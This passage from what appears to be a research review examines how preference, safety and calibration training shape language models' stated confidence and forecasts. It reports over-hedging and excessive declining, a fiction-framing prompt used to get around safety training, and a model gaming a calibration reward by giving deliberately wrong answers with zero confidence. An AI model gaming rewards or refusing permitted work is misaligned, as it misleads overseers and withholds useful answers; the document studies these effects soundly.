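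If larger models have the same weakness, hedging and overconfidence could have a common cause. A stated number that depends only weakly on the internal estimate will be too low when the model is very likely to be right and too high when it is likely to be wrong. Neither a reply of 50% nor a reply of 95% would then be good evidence of how much information the model has. Extremizing would not be enough to recover the missing information, which would require reading the activations or training the model to state a better number.

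Miao and Ungar tested only small models, and only on questions with answers that could be checked. A model's internal estimate of whether its answer is right is also different from a forecast of whether a bill will pass. The closest evidence for event forecasts is Yuan and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.1's written reasoning contained useful information that its probabilities did not reflect.

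## What does training on human preferences do to stated confidence?

Training on human preferences usually makes language models sound surer of their answers, but it can also teach them to hedge. The effect depends on what the raters (the people comparing the answers) prefer. In most studies below, raters or reward models favored answers without expressions of doubt. In the best-known exception, OpenAI told its raters to reward humility, and the resulting model hedged on simple questions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual answers rather than event forecasts.

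### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose an assistant can answer either "Canberra" or "I think it's Canberra", and raters choose the plain version 55% of the time. The developer trains the reward model so that the difference between the two scores matches the log-odds of the raters' choice, which is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The developer then trains the assistant to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. If this training works perfectly,

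new odds of the plain answer = old odds × e^(score difference / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so an assistant that used to hedge half the time would now hedge about 12% of the time. If 55% of the raters' choices had gone to the hedged version instead, it would hedge about 88% of the time.

Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. The calculation is the same whether or not Canberra is the right answer.

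Event forecasts work the same way. If raters tend to choose "60%" over "85%" for an election next year, the assistant will learn to say 60% even when its information supports 85%.

### Calibration before and after RLHF

The early evidence concerned token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that large base models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated. Raising the model's temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a question with two options, that setting divides the log-odds by 2.5, so 99% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 71%. RLHF had made the token probabilities too extreme but preserved most of the information in them.

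The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a similar change. On part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the base model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration was much worse after post-training, though OpenAI did not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other stages.

Tian and colleagues point to a likely reason. Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs, while RLHF rewards it for giving the answer that scores best. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first is right 70% of the time. The model earns the most reward by always giving the first answer, so that answer's token probability approaches 100%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

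Tian and colleagues found that written confidence often avoided this problem. Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed with the most common one. The table compares this estimate's calibration error with that of a probability the model wrote next to a single answer. TriviaQA contains trivia, SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions.

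| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, written | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, written | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
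| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

The written numbers were better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often only slightly. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped more. On SciQ, it cut the error of GPT-4's written confidence from 0.201 to 0.056.

On TriviaQA, Llama 2's written confidence had less than half the calibration error of the sampled estimate, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. After Tian and colleagues rescaled both to fit the outcomes, the written confidence had the worse Brier score, 0.186 against 0.156. The study didn't test what the same models would have written before RLHF.

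Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six newer open models before and after post-training. On MMLU, post-training raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 13 percentage points on average, ranging from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. Putting the question in chat format added almost 3 more points. Accuracy rose by about 4 points.

Written percentages also became less well calibrated in all six models, with an average calibration error of 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained models in chat format. Unlike in Tian and colleagues' tests, they were also less well calibrated than a measure based on token probabilities (the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct). But Tian and colleagues had each model rate its own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had it rate all four options, three of them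 wrong. A model that gives high confidence to every answer it rates does much worse on the second test.

### Is preference training to blame?

Post-training usually includes both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which of the two changed its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separated them by testing three versions of the same Mistral model: the base model, one with only instruction tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Base training and instruction tuning both use the log score, so this result is expected if the scoring rule explains the difference.

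But instruction tuning alone can also cause overconfidence. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three small base models on example answers, with no preference training, and tested them on multiple-choice questions in dozens of languages. On one exam, the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B rose from 33% to 37%, while its calibration error rose from 5 to 32 points. The calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B rose less, from 2 to 7 points. Mistral 7B became slightly better calibrated on a second exam. The log score rewards calibration on the training examples, but this does not guarantee calibration on other questions.

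The damage was also easy to prevent in Gemma. Huang and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every alternative instead of all of it to the example answer. The calibration error was then 4 points, and accuracy was almost the same.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) also found that instruction tuning consistently raised the confidence of three models, with little change in accuracy. So preference training can harm calibration, but an overconfident assistant may already have been overconfident before preference training.

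### Raters and reward models mark down doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 at different stages of training to find the source of overconfident language. When asked how certain they were, the base and instruction-tuned versions expressed doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") more often than certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). In the RLHF version, expressions of certainty were more common.

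They then searched four public preference datasets for such phrases. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). The raters seem to have disliked doubt without favoring emphatic certainty.

These differences are small, and they don't prove that the phrases affected the raters' choices. People may express doubt more often in answers that are worse for other reasons. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so it is weak evidence about human preferences.

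A test of a reward model avoids the first problem, because the researcher can change the phrase and keep the question the same. Zhou and colleagues gave one open reward model questions about capital cities, with answers that began in different ways. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty, so a plain style may be enough to make an assistant seem confident.

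Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the one then ranked first on a major reward-model benchmark. They compared answers phrased as "The answer is..." with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model should score a correct answer higher when it is stated plainly and a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. All five tended to score wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

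Fein and colleagues partly corrected this without retraining. They found the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. Afterward, the models tended to favor plain answers when they could already identify the right answer, and hedged answers when they couldn't. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias from a reward model can redirect training toward another.

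### Rewarding high numbers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers that raters had already compared and added a confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when its confidence score was high, even if raters had rejected that answer.

Their evidence that RLHF passes this bias on to the assistant is more mixed than their summary suggests. They trained Llama 3 8B with standard RLHF and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They report that calibration got worse, but this model's calibration error was lower after RLHF in 9 of the 12 tests.

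The model became slightly more confident, but its accuracy often rose by more. If a model is overconfident at every level of stated confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this calculation, Llama's average confidence was about 94% before RLHF and 95% after. Confidence rose in all 12 tests, but most of the overconfidence predated RLHF.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to favor high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and scores each answer with its confidence statement removed. It then calculates

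adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (confidence − 0.5).

An answer that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer one point below the average, the gain and loss are reversed.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the calibration error of Llama's direct answers was 0.173 after standard RLHF, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. Scores on a test of general conversation hardly changed. But neither correction made stated confidence a better guide to which answers were right. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.58 with standard RLHF, 0.56 with the retrained reward model and 0.58 with the adjusted reward. The corrections had mainly lowered the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

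Neither correction lowered Llama's confidence enough on hard questions. When Llama had to answer grade-school math problems without writing out any reasoning, it was right only about 11% of the time. Its average confidence, calculated as before, was still about 96% with the first correction and 91% with the second.

The adjusted reward is also not a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in stated confidence, so a model whose expected score is even slightly above average maximizes its expected reward by stating 100%. Both corrections also use raters' approval in place of correct answers, so on event forecasts they would reward high confidence in whatever forecast the raters liked.

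*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a different remedy, fine-tuning the model again after preference training. A model trained with DPO had a calibration error of 0.195. Adjusting its temperature reduced the error to 0.113, and the paper's basic fine-tuning method reduced it to 0.024. A second version, which adds calibration error to the training objective, reduced it to 0.090. A model trained only to reduce calibration error got it close to zero by guessing at random, and was right 25% of the time.

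### When training rewards hedging

The best-known example of preference training that led to hedging is InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI reports asking it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, listed factors such as the size of the cannonball, and offered several possible outcomes. The paper's own answer is that the pumpkin would probably explode. (The original GPT-3 had written that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in, so the hedging was arguably an improvement.)

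OpenAI suspected that its instructions were partly responsible for the hedging. It had told its raters, a group of about 40 contractors, to reward "epistemic humility", so they may have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference. This mechanism would produce hedging toward fifty percent, but the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI chose the example to illustrate the problem and did not measure how often the model hedged or train a second model with different instructions for comparison. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also mentions "excessively hedging" on harmless requests, and links such unwanted behavior to incomplete instructions for raters.

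Preference data can also favor hedging by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a control dataset in which the preferred answers averaged 6.05 hedge words and the rejected answers 4.43. But the preferred answers were also longer, so the rates per hundred tokens were nearly equal, at about 4.4 and 4.1. A reward model trained on such data might score hedged answers higher only because they tend to be long. This effect may matter less now, since Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalize long answers.

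Fine-tuning can cause underconfidence even without human raters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes a model trained to predict whether it would answer a trivia question correctly. Its predictions were well calibrated for trivia but mostly too low for other kinds of tasks. When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, they were low for nearly every question. Adding three more kinds of tasks to the training made the model overconfident instead of underconfident on mathematics problems, which neither training set included. Whether a model is underconfident or overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions can therefore depend on which kinds it was trained on.

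The same paper shows that a model can give probabilities near 50% before any RLHF. Base models judging whether their own answers were true typically gave "true" a probability close to 50% when the prompt included no examples of such judgments. Adding examples improved their calibration. A cluster of probabilities near 50% is therefore not enough to show that preference training caused it.

### Confident answers and timid forecasts

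The evidence that preference training discourages doubt in factual answers is much stronger than the evidence that it encourages hedging. Several groups, using different models and questions, have found that reward models are biased against expressions of doubt, while the evidence that preference training encourages hedging is mainly OpenAI's suspicion about InstructGPT. But the cannonball question asked for a prediction, and the reward-model tests mostly used questions with known answers, so preference training could affect predictions differently.

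The idea that training on human preferences made GPT-4's forecasts timid dates to at least 2023. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *are language models good at making predictions*, the writer gwern connected the forecasts collected by Schoenegger and Park to GPT-4's loss of calibration after post-training. The forecasts clustered around 60%, and gwern thought they looked as if training had made them "mealy-mouthed". But OpenAI reported the loss of calibration in token probabilities on exam questions, and the forecasts were not measurably closer to 50% than their accuracy warranted.

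In principle, training on human preferences could teach a model to state facts confidently but hedge its forecasts, because the reward model scores each answer together with its question. Raters may find "I think" needless when they can look up the answer, such as the capital of Australia, but find 92% reckless and 60% sensible in a forecast of next year's election, which they can't check. A reward model trained on their choices would then give higher scores to plain factual answers and moderate forecasts, and the assistant could learn to produce both.

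Some evidence suggests that models can learn such different habits. InstructGPT hedged in its prose, but its token probabilities suggested that it was more certain of its outputs on tests of social bias. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the same expression of confidence can go with different levels of accuracy on different sets of questions. Neither finding involves numerical forecasts.

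The bias toward high numbers that Leng and colleagues found could also bias event forecasts toward "yes" instead of causing hedging. A forecast of 5% is as confident as one of 95%, but if a reward model simply gives larger numbers higher scores, training would raise both.

Researchers could test directly whether preference training encourages hedging by having a reward model score many forecasts that give the same reasoning but different probabilities for events with known outcomes. If the highest-scoring probabilities were regularly closer to 50% than the outcomes justified, training on those scores would encourage hedging. Researchers would also need to compare one model's forecasts before and after preference training. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which studies confidence in factual answers, still lists comparing base, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions as a next step for explaining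 how the overconfidence arises inside the model.

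## Does safety training make models hedge?

Safety training could plausibly make models hedge, but the two papers best known for saying so did not test it, since neither compared a model's forecasts before and after such training. Halawi and colleagues offered the idea as a hypothesis, and Alur and colleagues named RLHF as the likely source of hedging. The nearest experiment made a small model much more cautious about investing, but turning down a risky bet is different from stating a moderate probability.

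### Where the claim comes from

The first version of the paper by Halawi and colleagues supports the hypothesis with two figures. On questions where the crowd's forecast was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy (the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%) was 7% higher, but its Brier score was 0.04 worse.

The paper does not state what either figure compares. The accuracy figure probably compares the system's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on others, while the Brier figure compares the system with the crowd. If so, the higher accuracy shows only that these questions were easy. It would look like hedging if the system had beaten the crowd on accuracy and lost on Brier score. But the paper reports that the crowd was well calibrated, and a calibrated crowd is right at least 95% of the time on such questions, so no system could be 7% more accurate.

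The difference of 0.04 has more than one possible explanation. The system might have said about 20% whenever the crowd said 1%, which would suggest hedging. Or it might have matched the crowd on 15 of 16 questions and, on the other, given 80% to an event the crowd put at 1%, which would be a plain mistake. Comparing the system's accuracy with the crowd's on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

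The version Halawi and colleagues published at NeurIPS is more cautious. It drops both figures and says the weakness is "possibly" due to hedging from safety training. It also cites a 2023 talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, about the imperfect goals that RLHF trains models toward. The limitations section leaves the hypothesis to future work.

Both versions illustrate hedging with the sample answer that the online commenter disputed. The question was whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by November 30, 2023. The system had articles from that day reporting that McCarthy had made no announcement, and the crowd's forecast had fallen to 1%. The system forecast 20%, and its reasoning included a warning against being "excessively confident in either direction".

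That warning could come from safety training, but it also echoes the researchers' prompt, in which they told GPT-4 to check whether its probability was "excessively confident or not confident enough". The McCarthy forecast came from a version of GPT-4 that they had fine-tuned on answers to prompts like this. They had designed the prompt partly to fix the overconfidence they saw in simpler tests. The models in those tests had already gone through post-training, so safety training had not been enough to prevent overconfidence.

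The choice of fine-tuning examples may also have contributed. Halawi and colleagues kept only answers that scored better than the crowd. If the crowd gives an event a 1% chance and it does not happen, only a forecast below 1% would score better. A model that rarely forecasts so low would produce few such examples, so the fine-tuned version would have had few very low forecasts to learn from.

Other sample answers from the same fine-tuned model do not show hedging. The model gave a 20% chance that Reddit would announce a change to its planned data-access fees, while the crowd gave 40%, and Reddit announced no change. For the question of whether Israel would openly carry out a deadly attack on Iran before 2024, the model started at 20% and wrote that this "may be too confident", which sounds like hedging, but then moved further from 50%, to 15%.

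To support their explanation, Alur and colleagues cite a general survey of RLHF, not an experiment on forecasts. Their explanation also covers more than safety training, because raters' preferences could teach a model to hedge even if its training included no harmful requests.

### Refusals and risk aversion

Safety training might teach a model to be cautious in general rather than only about harmful requests, and this caution could affect its forecasts of elections and share prices.

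Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested whether this kind of training changes a model's attitude to risk. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that had received little of it. They fine-tuned one copy for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, using about 60 question-and-answer pairs each, and a fourth copy on all 180 pairs. In a typical harmlessness example, the user asks how to make a bomb and the preferred answer is a refusal. They set aside a quarter of the examples to check the results.

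When Ouyang and colleagues asked the models about their attitude to risk, the original model mostly called itself risk-neutral, while the copy trained on all three aims called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. That copy also invested the least when offered a bet with an equal chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The shift was hard to reverse, even when the researchers told the models to prefer risk.

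This is not evidence of hedging toward fifty percent, because the prompt gives the probability of winning and the model has nothing to forecast. The bet also has an expected gain of zero, so even a slightly risk-averse model has reason to invest nothing.

In another of their tests, which is closer to forecasting, the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much each company was likely to invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the copy trained on harmlessness alone, and 0.001 for the copy trained on all three aims. The last copy's scores had no statistically significant relationship with what the companies later spent, and they resemble those of a forecaster who gives almost the same answer to every question.

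However, training on any one of the three aims, including harmlessness, improved the model's ability to predict spending. The harmlessness copy's lower average might reflect hedging that the researchers' regression could undo by rescaling the scores, or it might mean that the original model had been too optimistic. In either case, harmlessness training alone had not removed the useful information. The copy trained on all three aims may have lost that information because it became too cautious, or because fine-tuning damaged a small model in some other way.

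Ouyang and colleagues also compared 30 existing models, asking each one 180 times to describe its attitude to risk. Models that more often refused to answer tended to invest less of a $10 stake, by about 1.2 cents per refusal, or about $2.18 for a model that always refused. This fits the idea that models that refuse more are more cautious in general, but the models differed in many other ways, and the bet again measured preferences rather than forecasts.

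A better test would measure the probability and the decision separately. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) does this with tasks such as flying a simulated drone in uncertain wind. The model receives information step by step and states how risky the situation is before choosing what to do. If safety training made only its choices more cautious, the model would be risk-averse. If training raised every stated risk, the model would be alarmist. If training made the model hedge, it would overstate low risks and understate high ones.

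### Learning to say "I don't know"

Developers also train models to admit ignorance, and this can make them decline too often. Suppose a developer has a model answer each training question once, then trains it to say "I don't know" wherever that answer was wrong. On questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, 40% of the examples will teach it to decline. If it then declines 40% of similar questions, it will decline many that it would have answered correctly.

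A model can also hedge too much on unfamiliar questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a model that had learned to judge its knowledge of trivia mostly underestimated its ability on other kinds of tasks.

Forecasts seem especially exposed to this problem, because nobody knows for certain what will happen next year. A model that has learned to decline whenever it lacks a definite answer would decline most forecasting questions. If the prompt requires a number, the model's forecasts would cluster at exactly 50%, because that is the closest thing to declining.

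The LessWrong post *are language models good at making predictions* offers weak evidence that answers cluster at 50%. In the 2023 test it describes, GPT-4 gave probabilities for 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The prompt required a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and told GPT-4 to use the base rate if it could not answer. The post lists 24 of the questions, and GPT-4 answered exactly 50% to 11 of them. This was reasonable for questions with no usable content, such as one titled only "stonk". But GPT-4 also gave a 50% chance that US regulators would approve a birth control pill for sale without a prescription by the end of February 2023, although any one approval by a given date is usually unlikely.

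These answers could come from training to admit ignorance, or from how people use "fifty-fifty" in the base model's training text. Asking the base model the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

### Models that were overconfident after safety training

Across all 5,000 questions, GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it put at 20% happened about 35% to 40% of the time, and those it put at 80% happened about 60% to 75% of the time. Those two points correspond to a calibration slope of roughly 0.45, well below 1, even though GPT-4 had gone through RLHF and safety training. A model can therefore answer exactly 50% to many questions and still be overconfident when it gives other numbers.

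GPT-4 had no news articles in this test, and many of the questions concerned the private plans of Manifold users. Its calibration was good on sports and very bad on personal questions. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that Halawi and colleagues' system, which searched for news and averaged several forecasts, was underconfident. But it shows that safety training did not make GPT-4 hedge on every kind of question.

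Newer models also err in the opposite direction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 distinguished supported hypotheses from unsupported ones fairly well. Across random pairs of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they gave the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. But they used only a handful of probability values, and their estimates were biased away from the base rate of 50%. Telling models to start from 50% improved their scores somewhat.

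Safety training may move a model's forecasts toward 50% and still leave the model overconfident, if something else, such as a shortage of information, makes the forecasts too extreme. Measuring the training's effect therefore requires comparing the model's forecasts with those it made before safety training.

### Does a story bring out a better forecast?

If safety training suppresses a model's good forecasts, a prompt that gets around the training should bring them out. Presenting a request as fiction sometimes gets a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Lu tried this with forecasts in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, partly because earlier work had found that GPT-4 could name Grammy winners when asked to write a scene about the ceremony.

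Lu gave 12 models the same news summaries with two prompts. One asked directly for a forecast. The other asked for a script, set on the day the answer would become known, in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question. Lu stressed in the script prompt that the two are never wrong, because some models otherwise wrote scenes in which the experts regretted a failed prediction.

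The story made forecasts worse. Across 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models had worse Brier scores with the script, using the median of five forecasts per question. The score for o3 rose from 0.1352 to 0.1985, and only Qwen3 235B improved, from 0.1923 to 0.1871. On a separate set of 130 questions, with news collected before anyone knew the outcomes, 10 of the 12 models did worse with the script.

These results count against the idea that safety training hides a better forecast that the model already has, at least one that fiction can reveal. The two Claude Sonnet models became very underconfident in the story, but a release from caution should have made them more confident.

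But asking a model to write a script changes more than its willingness to answer. The model also has to produce a plausible scene, and suspense or a surprising result may make the scene better. Safety training could also teach a model to choose moderate numbers and leave it with no better forecast to reveal. A story might then get around a refusal without changing that habit.

### Would a base model forecast better?

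Several people have suggested that base models would make better-calibrated forecasts than assistants, because next-token training rewards calibration. Commenting on the post *are language models good at making predictions*, Tao Lin wrote that chat models are poorly calibrated, while base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated.

Another commenter, Sune, pointed out that this does not follow for written probabilities. A base model learns to predict what a writer would put next, so after the words "the probability is", it predicts the number a writer would give, which is only as well calibrated as the writer. A third commenter, justinpombrio, added that if people round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a base model will do the same.

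Sune described a different way to get a forecast from a base model. A researcher would have the model continue a written account of the situation many times and count how often the event happens in the continuations. If it happens in 70 out of 100, the forecast is 70%. The forecast would be well calibrated only if the account was representative and the model's training texts had no bias toward certain endings. News and fiction both tend to describe things that happen rather than things that don't, so this method might overestimate the chance of an event.

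Few tests have been done of base models on real forecasting questions. After the 2024 bot tournament, the organizers had not yet found any entrant who claimed to have used one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models on exam questions before and after post-training, and found that post-training made them too sure of their answers. If the same is true of event forecasts, a base model would be less confident than the assistant built from it, the opposite of what the safety-training hypothesis predicts.

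### Penalties for confident mistakes

Developers may also cause hedging by penalizing confident mistakes more than vague answers. If an assistant gives a 95% chance to an event that does not happen, the forecast looks bad. A single forecast of 60% never looks as bad, even when the evidence supported 85%.

Developers do not ask for vagueness in their published rules. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated about its confidence and generally to avoid deliberate vagueness. It also lists needless caveats among the failures of an overcautious assistant. OpenAI ranked five outcomes in the first version of its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, in May 2024. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

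A ranking like this is compatible with almost any amount of hedging because it does not specify how much better each outcome is than the next. Suppose the first four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and a confident wrong answer is worth w points. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of 4p + w(1 − p) if it answers confidently and 3p + (1 − p) if it hedges. The table shows when the confident answer is the best choice.

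| Points for a confident wrong answer | Best to answer confidently when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −4 | 83% |
| −20 | 95% |

In the first row, a hedged answer is never the best choice, because below 50% the model does better by not answering. In the last row, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is between 50% and 95%. All three rows are consistent with the ranking, so a developer could follow the written rule and still train a model to hedge heavily. Whether this happens depends on the scores the reward model gives in practice, which are not in the published rules.

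### An experiment that could identify the cause

To find out whether safety training causes hedging, a developer could have the base model forecast a set of events, then have it forecast the same events again after instruction tuning, RLHF for helpfulness, and safety training. Any stage might change forecasts just by adding more training, so the developer should also train a copy that gets harmless examples in place of the safety examples. If safety examples are mixed into several stages, the developer should replace them in all of those stages.

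Every version of the model should receive the same articles and prompt. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the prompt should contain a few worked forecasts that show the format, with probabilities spread across the whole scale. The questions should include some with nearly certain answers, because the test can't detect a model's failure to forecast 2% if the evidence never supports 2%.

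Researchers should score single forecasts, because averaging can move forecasts toward 50% even when the model doesn't hedge. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) has a useful design to follow, although it studied a different kind of training. It compared one model before and after training on 965 questions held out from that training. It took five forecasts per question and kept all five together when resampling questions to estimate the uncertainty of its results.

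The main measurement would be the calibration slope at each stage, along with the general lean toward "yes" or "no". If the slope rose well above 1 after safety training but not in the copy trained without safety examples, safety training would be the likely cause. If the base model already had a slope above 1, the cause would be its training texts or the prompt.

A rise in the slope from 0.7 to 1 would be harder to interpret. Random variation makes single forecasts too extreme, and post-training can make a model's answers more consistent from run to run. The slope would then rise because the forecasts had become less noisy, not because the model had started to hedge. Reporting how much the five forecasts differ at each stage would help identify this effect.

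The slope would also fail to show hedging in a model that says exactly 50% on some questions and uses its evidence fully on the rest. Researchers should therefore count answers of exactly 50% at each training stage and check whether resolution falls. Safety training would have caused hedging, even with a slope of 1, if it made these answers more common on questions that the earlier version could separate into more and less likely.

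## Can scoring rules teach a model to state informative confidence in its answers?

Adding a scoring rule to the reward makes a model's stated confidence much better calibrated. It usually also makes the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but this improvement is smaller and less reliable, especially on kinds of questions the model was not trained on. All the experiments below trained small open models, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

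### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Developers commonly train models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes several replies to each question, a program checks the answers, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.3 and "I don't know" gets 0, so the model learns to guess.

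This reward does not depend on stated confidence. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 30% confidence or 99%, so the reward does not train the model to state the lower number.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The calibration error after training was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, so the model was evidently stating close to 100% confidence almost every time. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

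### Adding the Brier score

Damani and colleagues' alternative, which they call RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts the Brier score of that number from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)².

A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

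p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Because the Brier score is proper, the best confidence q to state for any answer is p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

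The reward also discourages hedging. When an answer has an 85% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.72 for a stated confidence of 85%, 0.70 for 100%, and 0.66 for 60%.

The first term, c, is necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is 0 whether its answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. The model can therefore avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular might exploit a calibration-only reward this way.

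### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

If the log score takes the place of the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is p minus the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under either reward.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier score | Expected reward with the log score |
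|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, an honest attempt has a lower expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer unless its chance of being right is above about 65%. Among answers with less than about a 27% chance of being right, the less likely ones have a higher expected reward.

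The log score causes this problem because its penalties have no limit. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper score can replace the Brier score if the reward for being right is large enough. Giving the log score less weight also helps. At a tenth of its usual weight, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt only if the attempt's chance of being right is below about 0.01%.

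### The same reward from users' tolerance for error

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group whose tests of scientific forecasting were discussed earlier, arrived at the same reward from a different goal. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, they wanted a model that would answer only when its chance of being right was at least t, a threshold each user could choose.

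The researchers first put a threshold t in the prompt and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering scores higher on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above t. But the small Qwen model they trained declined at about the same rate at every threshold, and it declined too often even at t = 0.

They then had the model state a confidence q and applied a fixed rule that shows the answer if q is at least t and declines otherwise. They also changed the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining, which keeps the break-even point at t. To get a single reward, they averaged the points over all values of t from 0 to 1.

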